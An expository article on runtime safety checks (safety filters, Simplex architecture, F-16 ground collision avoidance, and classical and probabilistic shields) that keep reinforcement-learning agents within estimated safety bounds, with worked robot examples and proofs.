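# Runtime checks that keep learning agents within estimated safety bounds

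## What a runtime safety check does

A runtime safety check sits between a decision-making system and the machine or environment it controls. The check tests each action the system proposes against a safety limit, then allows the action, changes it, or switches control to a simpler and safer controller. Engineers have long used such checks to protect aircraft and industrial plants from errors by pilots and complicated control software. More recently, researchers have applied them to systems that learn their behaviour from data. Because several fields developed the idea separately, it has several names. It is called run-time assurance in aviation, a safety filter in control theory, and a shield in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets its specification.

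A learning agent chooses actions by a rule, called its policy, that it has learned or is still learning from data or experience. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its policy over many episodes to collect more reward. The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state.

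This process doesn't guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, attributes the problem partly to exploration, in which an agent has to try actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know, including some that do harm. Designers can penalize harmful actions, but an agent may choose one even after it has finished exploring and acts on its best current knowledge. A runtime check leaves the policy unchanged and limits which of its choices reach the motors.

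### Unsafe states that are not yet failures

A safety requirement starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter, such as collisions. Refusing only the actions whose next state is in the failure set doesn't work for systems with momentum, because a system can be outside the set and still have no available action that will keep it out. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods from control theory, gives the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

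The check therefore needs a safe set, made up of states from which some available behaviour can keep the system out of the failure set permanently. Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as one that contains no failure state and has a policy that keeps the system inside the set from any starting state in it. Control theorists call the second property controlled invariance. It allows a check to show that the system can stay safe indefinitely without simulating an unlimited future.

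Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at speed $v$, with distance $d$ remaining, and its designers estimate that it can brake at 2 m/s². Braking from speed $v$ at a constant rate $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, here $v^2/4$, so the safe set is every combination of speed and distance with $d \geq v^2/4$. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.0 m to stop, so with 0.9 m left it is already outside the safe set, even though it hasn't hit the wall.

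The figure of 2 m/s² is a bound estimate, which is an estimated limit on a quantity that matters for safety. The designers need a deceleration that the real brakes will always reach, and they have to get it from a model or measurements.

Some safe sets are easy to find and nearly useless. A robot that stands still in an unobstructed spot will never hit a static obstacle, so the set of all resting positions qualifies. As Hsu and colleagues remark, customers might return a robot that never moves. The practical difficulty is to find a safe set large enough to work in, and the ideal is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which safety is possible at all. For a robot that can only speed up or slow down in a straight line, $d \geq v^2/4$ is the maximal set. (If it could also swerve, some states closer to the wall would be safe too.)

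### Monitor, fallback and rule for intervening

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into three components. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is within the limit. The fallback is a policy designed only for safety, which for the robot means full braking. The intervention rule determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action.

Suppose the robot makes a decision every 0.1 s and the agent proposes to continue at 2 m/s. The robot would cover 0.2 m during that step and then need another 1.0 m to stop, so the monitor should allow the action only if at least 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m remain. At 1.25 m, it allows the robot to continue. At the next decision only 1.05 m remain, so the monitor rejects the action and the robot brakes to a halt 5 cm from the wall. A monitor that checked only for a collision within the next step would have allowed the robot to continue until 0.05 m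 remained, and the robot would then have hit the wall at about 1.95 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

The same arithmetic works for other actions. Each row below assumes that the robot starts the step at 2 m/s.

| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 1 m/s² | 0.205 m | 2.1 m/s | 1.103 m | 1.308 m |
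| Continue | 0.200 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.000 m | 1.200 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.195 m | 1.9 m/s | 0.903 m | 1.098 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.190 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.810 m | 1.000 m |

With 1.10 m remaining, continuing fails the test, but braking at half strength passes. The robot's response therefore depends on the rule for intervening. The simplest rule is a switch, which applies the fallback if the proposal fails, so the robot brakes as hard as it can. An optimising rule selects the passing action closest to the proposal, so the robot would brake at about 1 m/s². Switches are easier to build and verify. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that abrupt interventions can wear out actuators and jolt passengers, and that a system that repeatedly reaches the limit may switch back and forth between its two controllers.

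### Why one step of lookahead is enough

A test of a single 0.1 s step can protect the robot for the rest of its operation, by a short induction. Let $S$ be a safe set, and let the fallback be a policy that keeps the system inside $S$. The check executes the proposed action if every state that action could lead to lies in $S$, and otherwise executes the fallback's action.

1. The system starts in a state $x_0$ that belongs to $S$.
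2. Suppose that after $k$ steps the state $x_k$ belongs to $S$. If the proposed action passed the test, then $x_{k+1}$ belongs to $S$, because that is what the test established. If it failed, the system executes the fallback's action, and $x_{k+1}$ belongs to $S$ because the fallback never leads out of it.
3. So every state the system visits belongs to $S$. Since $S$ contains no failure state, the system never fails.

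For the robot, we can track this with a single number, the spare distance $m = d - v^2/4$. Full braking leaves $m$ unchanged because the stopping distance shrinks by as much as the robot advances. Continuing at 2 m/s reduces $m$ by 0.2 m. The monitor allows that only when $m$ is at least 0.2 m, so $m$ never becomes negative.

The proof does not depend on the agent's policy, which can be random, half-trained or malicious and can change from one step to the next. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version for any policy. The method suits agents that are still learning mainly because nobody has to redo the safety argument after each update. Hsu and colleagues' version also shows that the check can work without an explicit description of $S$. It is enough that the monitor approves an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, whether or not the fallback ever runs.

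Looking one step ahead takes little computation only because $S$ already accounts for the whole future. Most of the work is in finding $S$, or a fallback good enough to replace it, and the main kinds of runtime check differ mostly in how they do this.

### What the proof takes for granted

The induction is hard to argue with, so any doubt about a runtime check has to be about its premises.

The model has to cover everything that can really happen. Hsu and colleagues write the next state as $f(x, u, d)$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the action and $d$ (not the robot's distance) is a disturbance from a set $D$ that represents wind, motor wear and errors in the model itself. "Every state it could lead to" means every state that some disturbance in $D$ produces. The guarantee no longer holds if a gust is stronger than any in $D$, or if the robot brakes more weakly on some floor than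 its designers estimated. A model that jumps from one decision to the next can also miss a failure that happens in between, and designers have to rule this out separately. The robot's model cannot miss a collision this way, because the robot moves towards the wall in a straight line and cannot pass through a collision and out again.

The sensors have to identify the system's state correctly. When they can't do so exactly, the monitor has to check that an action is safe in every state consistent with the readings. Hsu and colleagues apply this approach to a robot that explores an unmapped building and takes an action only if it could still stop afterward within space already known to be free. Their proof requires that the robot's position is known exactly, that nothing else in the building moves, and that the robot's perception never marks occupied space as free. The last condition is hard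 to meet with a camera and a neural network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

The fallback must work from every state in the safe set and must be running when the system needs it, so the check must reach its verdict in time. The system must also start inside the safe set. If it ends up outside, through chance or an inaccurate model, the theorem no longer applies, though designers can still specify an emergency action such as braking or landing.

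Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee is always conditional, in reply to critics who sometimes object that this kind of work chases an impossible "absolute safety". A guarantee rules out a specified class of failures under specified conditions. The car industry similarly defines an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which a vehicle was built. This seems to be the right reading of the theorems, and it means that a guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence that its conditions hold.

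### The perfect safety filter

If the premises hold, the check does not reduce performance in the ideal case. Hsu and colleagues describe a "perfect" safety filter that uses the maximal safe set and overrides an action only if that action could take the system out of the set at the next step. They show that the best performance achievable under this filter equals the best achievable by any safe policy.

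Outside the maximal safe set, no policy can rule out an eventual failure. A policy that meets the safety requirement therefore never proposes an action that could lead there, so a perfect filter never changes its actions. Because this includes the best safe policy, one team can build the filter without considering the task and leave safety out of the agent's training, which another team can handle.

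The result concerns what remains achievable behind the filter and doesn't guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will find the best policy. Hsu and colleagues state a larger limitation: nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Real checks use smaller safe sets and refuse some actions that would have been safe. A check that refuses few such actions is called permissive, and much of the research in this area makes checks more permissive by using more computing time, making stronger assumptions or accepting weaker guarantees.

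### Lists, probabilities and two kinds of error

A check can also act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions. Researchers call this pre-shielding, and they call correcting an action the agent has already chosen post-shielding. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pre-shielding is simple to add if the learning algorithm has a version that accepts forbidden actions as an input, as several common algorithms do, and it leaves the final choice with the agent. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm but can disturb learning. For example, suppose the agent proposes to accelerate and the check brakes instead. If the training software credits the resulting reward to accelerating, the agent wrongly learns that accelerating led to that reward. Crediting the reward to the action the system executed avoids this error.

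Either way, as long as the check's rules stay fixed, the environment and the check together form another MDP. A learning algorithm that converges for MDPs in general will therefore also converge with the check in place.

Guarantees also differ in strength. An absolute guarantee covers every disturbance in the model, however unlikely, which amounts to treating the environment as an opponent. This is sometimes too strict to be usable. For example, a delivery drone can't rule out every collision if other aircraft may behave arbitrarily, so a check that required certainty would keep it on the ground. A probabilistic guarantee requires only that the probability of failure stay below a risk limit. The limit usually applies over a fixed number of steps, because an event with a small chance at every step becomes nearly certain if the system runs for long enough. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic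 guarantee appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but are warier of it for cars, where rare events that barely affect a statistical assessment can be fatal.

A check can miss a danger or intervene when there was none. The induction deals only with missed dangers. Under the definition that Hsu and colleagues use, a monitor may approve only safe actions, but it may reject any action, safe or not. A monitor that approved nothing except braking would therefore satisfy the theorem. This is why the rate of needless interventions has to be measured, and how much it matters depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where missing a person is much worse than reopening needlessly, with fighter aircraft, where a needless intervention interrupts the mission and may lead the pilot to switch the system off.

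### From Simplex to ground collision avoidance

The design of monitor, fallback and switch goes back to the Simplex architecture, which was originally developed for industrial computing, not machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their control software while it ran. The usual protection, several identical computers that vote, made this difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead pairs controllers that behave differently but satisfy the same safety requirements, so that a trusted one can take over from a new one.

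Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose that engineers have proved a slow program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, with a safeguard that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then check in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct. Control systems are harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead requires only that the command leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should stay within the range that a secondary controller, derived from the older 747,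 can handle.

The best-known runtime check in service is probably the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's monitor compares a predicted flight path with a digital map of the terrain. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g climb. Its rule for intervening is a switch that returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

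The designers ranked the collision avoidance system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of which activations count as a nuisance, pilots dove at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if, when it happens, less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground.

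Because of this priority, the induction does not always hold. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can override it or switch it off. In all these situations the aircraft can leave the safe set without Auto GCAS intervening, so although it is a very good safety device, it does not provide the theorem's guarantee.

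The system still has a strong record. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announcing the system's installation on Israel's F-16s, said it had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s between entering service in 2014 and December 2026 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). This count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths.

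A learning agent can take the pilot's place in this arrangement with little change to the check, but the system then needs a way to decide when the agent gets control back. In traditional Simplex, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. That makes sense for a faulty software upgrade, but it would end an agent's training at the first mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) therefore adds a rule for switching back and uses the moments when the check stepped in to retrain the agent. Its case studies include a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

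The trusted fallback controller can also be less trustworthy than Sha had in mind. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

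## Tables of safe actions computed in advance

If a system has a limited number of states and actions, a computer can find the maximal safe set exactly and list the safe actions for each state in a table before the system starts. The runtime check then only has to look them up. This is the classical shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learning agents from earlier work on conventional software.

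### From a requirement to a game

Designers first write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that follows the system's behaviour step by step and enters an error state as soon as the system breaks the requirement. The automaton needs more memory for rules about timing than for a rule such as "never hit the wall", which requires almost none. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to track how long ago the valve last moved.

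The program also needs a finite model of the environment, which lists every possible outcome of each action but not its probability. In the tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The program pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the model and treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the possible outcomes, and the environment wins if the automaton enters its error state. The program treats the environment as an opponent, even if the real environment isn't hostile, so that the agent's safety doesn't depend on which of the possible outcomes occurs.

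The tank's game has 602 states, and the resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In that time 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The 93-litre limit follows from the requirement and the model, and the designers never specified it themselves.

### Working backwards from the wall

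A coarse version of the robot from the previous section shows how the program solves such a game. The robot has 0 to 9 free squares in front of it and a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step, it brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, then moves forward by its new speed. Its speed changes by at most 1 per step. The floor is slippery, and the environment controls whether a moving robot slides one square further. The robot crashes if it moves more squares than are free. This gives 40 states, plus one for the crash.

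The program marks dangerous states in rounds, starting from the crash. Under the rule in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each round marks every state where, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can respond with an outcome that is already marked. The program stops when a round marks no new states.

1. In round 1, the program looks for states in which every action could cause an immediate crash. At speed 2, the robot can brake to speed 1, but it still moves one square and may slide another, so it is in danger with 0 or 1 free squares. At speed 3, braking takes up to three squares, so 0, 1 and 2 free squares are dangerous. At speeds 0 and 1 the robot can stop where it is.
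2. In round 2, consider speed 3 with 4 free squares. If the robot brakes and slides, it ends up at speed 2 with 1 free square, which round 1 marked. Keeping its speed is worse. The program therefore marks this state, and for the same reason it marks speed 3 with 3 free squares. With 5 free squares, braking leaves at least 2 at speed 2, which is safe.
3. Round 3 adds nothing, so the computation is complete.

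The numbers below show the round in which the program marked each dangerous state.

| Speed | 0 free squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | safe |

The 33 unmarked states form the maximal safe set of this model. The program then goes through them and keeps each action whose possible outcomes are all safe, which produces the shield:

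| Free squares | At speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | stay | brake | none | none |
| 2 to 4 | stay, accelerate | brake, keep | brake | none |
| 5 to 8 | stay, accelerate | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep | brake |
| 9 | stay, accelerate | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep |

A robot that starts in a safe state never reaches an entry that says "none".

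### Why the shield refuses no safe action

One of the table's two guarantees is that no failure occurs in the model. The proof is the same induction as before. Every permitted action leads only to safe states, and every safe state has at least one permitted action, because otherwise the program would have marked it unsafe.

The shield also permits every safe action. Each action it refuses could lead to a marked state, and from a state marked in round $k$ the environment can force a failure within $k$ steps, whatever the agent does. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) express this result in another way in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Combining all possible shields for a requirement, so that every action permitted by at least one of them is permitted, gives the most permissive shield. The combination is safe because the safety of a state doesn't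 depend on how the system got there, so an agent can follow one safe strategy for a while and then switch to another.

Both guarantees hold when the acceptable risk is zero. In a finite model every possible outcome has a positive probability, so if the environment can force a failure from a state, the probability of failure there is above zero whatever the agent does. The game therefore doesn't need to include the size of the probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate the result for a risk limit of zero and prove that no shield can offer both guarantees in every model when the limit is above zero.

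The drawback is that the shield does not distinguish unlikely crashes from likely ones. Suppose the robot is at speed 3 with 8 free squares, and its next action would be to keep that speed. If it brakes at every later step, it will crash only if it slides three times in a row. If each slide has an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, the risk is one in a billion, but the table still excludes the action.

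This can make a classical shield very restrictive. Heck and colleagues tested one in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, using an agent that pursued reward and disregarded safety. The shield permitted only 2% of the agent's actions. In a battery-management task, it permitted 77% of the actions of a similar agent and 98% of those of an agent trained to be cautious. The amount of interference therefore depends heavily on both the environment and the agent.

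The second guarantee, like the first, applies only to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues show that each refused action would be risky in at least one environment consistent with the model, but it may not be risky in the real environment.

### The cost of building and using the table

The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The program can achieve this by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions it hasn't yet ruled out. Whenever it marks a state, it follows the arrows leading into that state backwards and updates the counts, processing each arrow at most once. It marks another state when that state's count reaches zero.

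The graph can be enormous because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. One robot has 40 states, two independent robots have 1,600 combined states, and five have about 102 million. Timing rules also multiply the total. If the robot had to hold each new speed for three steps, the automaton would need a counter with three values, which would turn 40 states into 120. Ten separate rules of this kind could multiply the number of states by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

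Splitting the problem among several shields can shorten the computation. Brorholt and colleagues studied a line of ten cars in which the nine behind the front car have learned controllers, and gave each of the nine its own shield. Each shield covers only three variables: the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Their first attempt failed because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it. They then designed each shield on the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. Across their case studies, this method cut the computation from hours to seconds, and the cars don't need to communicate on the road.

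Looking up an action takes little time or memory by comparison. In the tests by Heck and colleagues, the classical shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second on one processor core, including the time to simulate the environment. The models ranged from 15 to about 87,000 states, and queries on the largest were only slightly slower than on the smallest. The shield added at most 10.5 MB of memory. The reported speeds are averages and don't bound the time of the slowest lookup.

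Designers have to divide continuous quantities such as distance into cells, and smaller cells make the shield more precise but the table bigger. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compresses the table into a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that ends in a list of permitted actions. The tool also uses simulations to approximate parts of the computation that are hard to do exactly, so the shield's quality depends on whether the simulations include the worst outcomes.

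### Leaving out variables that don't affect safety

A shield needs a much simpler model of the world than the agent does. If the robot also had to track which of 100 possible addresses a parcel was going to, its full model would have 4,000 states. But the destination has no effect on braking, so the program would compute the same result 100 times for every combination of speed and distance. Designers can leave the destination out and keep the 40-state table. They would have to include the battery's charge, however, if a low battery weakened the brakes.

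Alshiekh and colleagues used this approach with *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Their agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. In a driving simulation, the shield needed only a record of which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds.

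Such a simplification preserves safety if it includes everything that could happen in the original. If it merges states that differ in ways that affect safety, the shield has to treat them all like the most dangerous one, so it blocks more actions. The system also needs a reliable way to translate its observations into the simplified states. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, leave this translation to the user, except in a set of grid worlds for which their software generates the model automatically.

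Simplification lets the method handle much larger environments, but how much larger depends on the software. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best approaches can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer say their own tool is limited to small models because it stores every state individually.

### Computing the table while the agent moves

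A system may visit only a tiny fraction of the states in its table. Online shielding therefore postpones the analysis until the system is running and examines only the states it could reach soon. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that does this analysis between an agent's decisions. For example, a robot that has just entered a corridor doesn't have to choose again until the next junction. While it drives there, the computer builds a model of everything the robot and its neighbours could do during the next few steps. It then calculates the risk of each choice at the junction and blocks those that are too risky. If a neighbour commits to a route in the meantime, the computer can rule out its other routes and update the results.

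The method's developers tested it on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each player has to avoid hitting the other snake or its own tail. They timed 200 computations for each setting:

| Steps of lookahead | Computation time |
|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second in every case |
| 20 | under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| close to 30 | more than 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

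For comparison, an earlier table for a similar game, with a lookahead of only 10 steps, took about six hours to compute in advance. Longer snakes greatly increase the total number of states but had little effect on the online computation time. That time grew exponentially with the lookahead, however, and has no guaranteed maximum. Könighofer and colleagues therefore consider the online method suitable only if the agent doesn't have to decide at every step and can safely wait when the answer is late.

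An online shield with a short lookahead can also miss a danger, because it has no precomputed safe set that accounts for the whole future. If the robot at speed 3 with 8 free squares keeps its speed and slides, it will have 4 free squares left. If it then brakes, it won't crash in the second step even if it slides again. A two-step lookahead would therefore approve keeping the speed, although a third slide would cause a crash.

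Three steps are enough for this robot, because the backward computation found all the dangerous states within two rounds and the proposed action adds one step. For a larger system, designers may not know how many rounds the full computation would need, and if they could run it to find out, they wouldn't need the online method. The developers recommend that the lookahead exceed the number of steps between neighbouring decision points. This makes the agent less likely to reach a junction where every option is bad, but doesn't rule it out.

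### How shields affect learning

Shields often help agents learn faster, because the agents spend less time on actions that end in failure. Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without shields in four settings. In the driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without the shield, but shielded agents found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

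In their fourth setting, a robot in a grid world had to visit several regions without hitting walls or, in one version, a moving opponent. Building the shields took 0.6 to 2 seconds. Some agents proposed a single action, while others ranked their three best and let the shield pick the first safe one. Ranking let the learning algorithm update its estimates for up to four actions after one refusal. On the 15-by-9 grid, the only shielded agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. The other shielded agents learned worse paths.

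More recent experiments also show faster learning, though again in small simulated worlds. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In one, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, and the shield allowed no risk of the agent being caught. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the adversary kept catching it. In the other, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in a given direction. Agents with shields set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling in.

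A shield that accepts no risk can also lower an agent's final reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with a delivery drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course in each cell. With a risk limit of zero, the drone had to fly all the way around a building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it could take a shorter route between buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward.

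An agent can learn faster under a shield without learning to be safe. In one *Snake* experiment, an agent trained with an online shield won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent that never had one won 54. But in further experiments with neural networks, the developers switched the shields off after training, and most of the agents trained with shields then collided more often than agents trained without them. This happened even with some agents that had been penalized for every blocked action. An agent that has never experienced a collision has had little chance to learn what leads to one, so the shield has to stay on after training.

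## Checks that permit a small probability of failure

A classical shield blocks any action that carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of a crash, and in some systems that would rule out every action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model that omits these failures is too optimistic, but one that lets the brakes fail at any time is too pessimistic, because it makes nearly every moving state dangerous. Designers can instead give each kind of failure a probability and set a risk limit above zero.

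A nonzero limit on the probability of failure makes the check much harder to design. When the limit is zero, a shield can allow or block an action based on the current state alone, because no risk is acceptable. When the limit is 1%, an agent may be free to take a 1% risk now or a 1% risk later, but not both. Whether an action is acceptable then depends on what the agent did before and on what it would do in other situations. A policy is safe in this setting if its total probability of failure, counted from the start, is within the limit.

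### Comparing each action with the safest one

The usual approach sidesteps this difficulty by comparing each action with the safest one available at that moment. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced it as the δ-shield. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits $a$ if

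$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \leq V_{\min}(s),$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 everything does.

The computer can store the risks in a table, and designers can change δ during operation without recomputing them. The shield also always allows at least the safest action. This is useful in a game such as *Pac-Man*, where ghosts can trap the player where every move is risky. Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on this game, with risks calculated over the next ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with two ghosts, it won 40% with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won either way, because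 ten steps of lookahead were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. The shield still raised its average score there from −129 to 340, but took about five and a half hours to compute.

When the safest action carries no risk, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, so for any δ above zero the shield blocks every action with any risk and behaves like a classical shield. An additive version avoids this by permitting any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest one by no more than a fixed margin. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines this margin with a fixed threshold. Its shield permits every action after which the agent could still keep its risk over the next several steps below the threshold. If no action qualifies, the shield instead permits those whose risk is within the margin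 of the safest one's.

These shields do not track the risks the agent has already taken. They also calculate each action's risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which it may not do. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can therefore lead to failure with high probability, even though the shield permitted each one. They considered assuming the worst about the agent's later choices, but found that this could leave the agent with no permitted action.

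### Two acceptable risks that break the limit

A small example from Heck and colleagues shows the problem. We can picture it as a robot's trip with two junctions. At each junction, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing or a detour with no risk. After the second junction, it must cross a final stretch with an unavoidable 10% chance of crashing. The risk limit for the whole trip is 20%.

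| First junction | Second junction | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | 0.100 |
| Shortcut | Detour | 0.190 |
| Detour | Shortcut | 0.190 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 0.271 |

The robot can take either shortcut and stay within the limit, but not both. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits both, because at each junction the shortcut's risk of 0.19 is less than twice the safest action's risk of 0.1. A fixed threshold of 0.2 would also permit both, because 0.19 is below it.

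The excess can be much larger on longer trips. If a check lets an agent take an additional 1% risk at every step, the agent has about a 39% chance of failing within 50 steps.

To enforce the limit, a shield has to record what happened at the first junction and permit the second shortcut only if the robot took the detour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses this option but favors measuring risk from the present moment onwards, on the grounds that a check with memory blocks actions because of earlier risks that did no harm. The objection has some merit, since a robot that has survived the first shortcut faces a risk of only 0.19 if it takes the second, and surviving the first doesn't make the second more dangerous. But robots that take both shortcuts will crash on about 271 of every 1,000 trips, and the limit was meant to keep that number to about 200. If the limit applies to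 whole missions, the check has to count risks that the agent took and survived.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Memory solves the problem of the two junctions, but a harder problem remains. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is an MDP in which no shield has both of these properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, its probability of failure with the shield in place is within the limit.
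- **Full permissiveness:** the shield never changes an action of a policy that is already safe.

A classical shield has both when the limit is zero. For a limit of 0.5, the proof needs only a very small MDP. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room 1 or room 2. In each room, it can park, which is safe, or drive off a ledge, which is certain to destroy it. A robot that drives off the ledge only in room 1 fails half the time, so its policy counts as safe, as does the policy of driving off only in room 2. A robot that drives off in both rooms always fails.

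Now suppose that the reckless robot is in room 1 and proposes to drive off the ledge. The shield has two options.

1. It can stop the robot. But a robot that is reckless only in room 1 would have made the same proposal after the same history, so the shield would have stopped that robot too. Since that robot's policy is safe, the shield is not fully permissive.
2. It can let the robot drive. It must then stop the reckless robot in room 2, because otherwise the robot would always fail. But in room 2 the shield can't distinguish this robot from one that is reckless only there, so it would stop that robot as well. That policy is also safe, so again the shield is not fully permissive.

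The proof covers other limits by adding some risk before the coin toss. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the robot fails immediately with probability 0.05, finishes safely with probability 0.85 and reaches the coin toss with probability 0.10. Its total risk is within 0.1 exactly when its risk from the coin toss onwards is within 0.5, so the same argument applies.

The two properties conflict in this MDP because the probability of failure depends on every possible history, and a shield can use only the one that occurred. In room 1, the shield would need information about what the robot would have done in room 2. The theorem does not imply that the properties conflict in every MDP.

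### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

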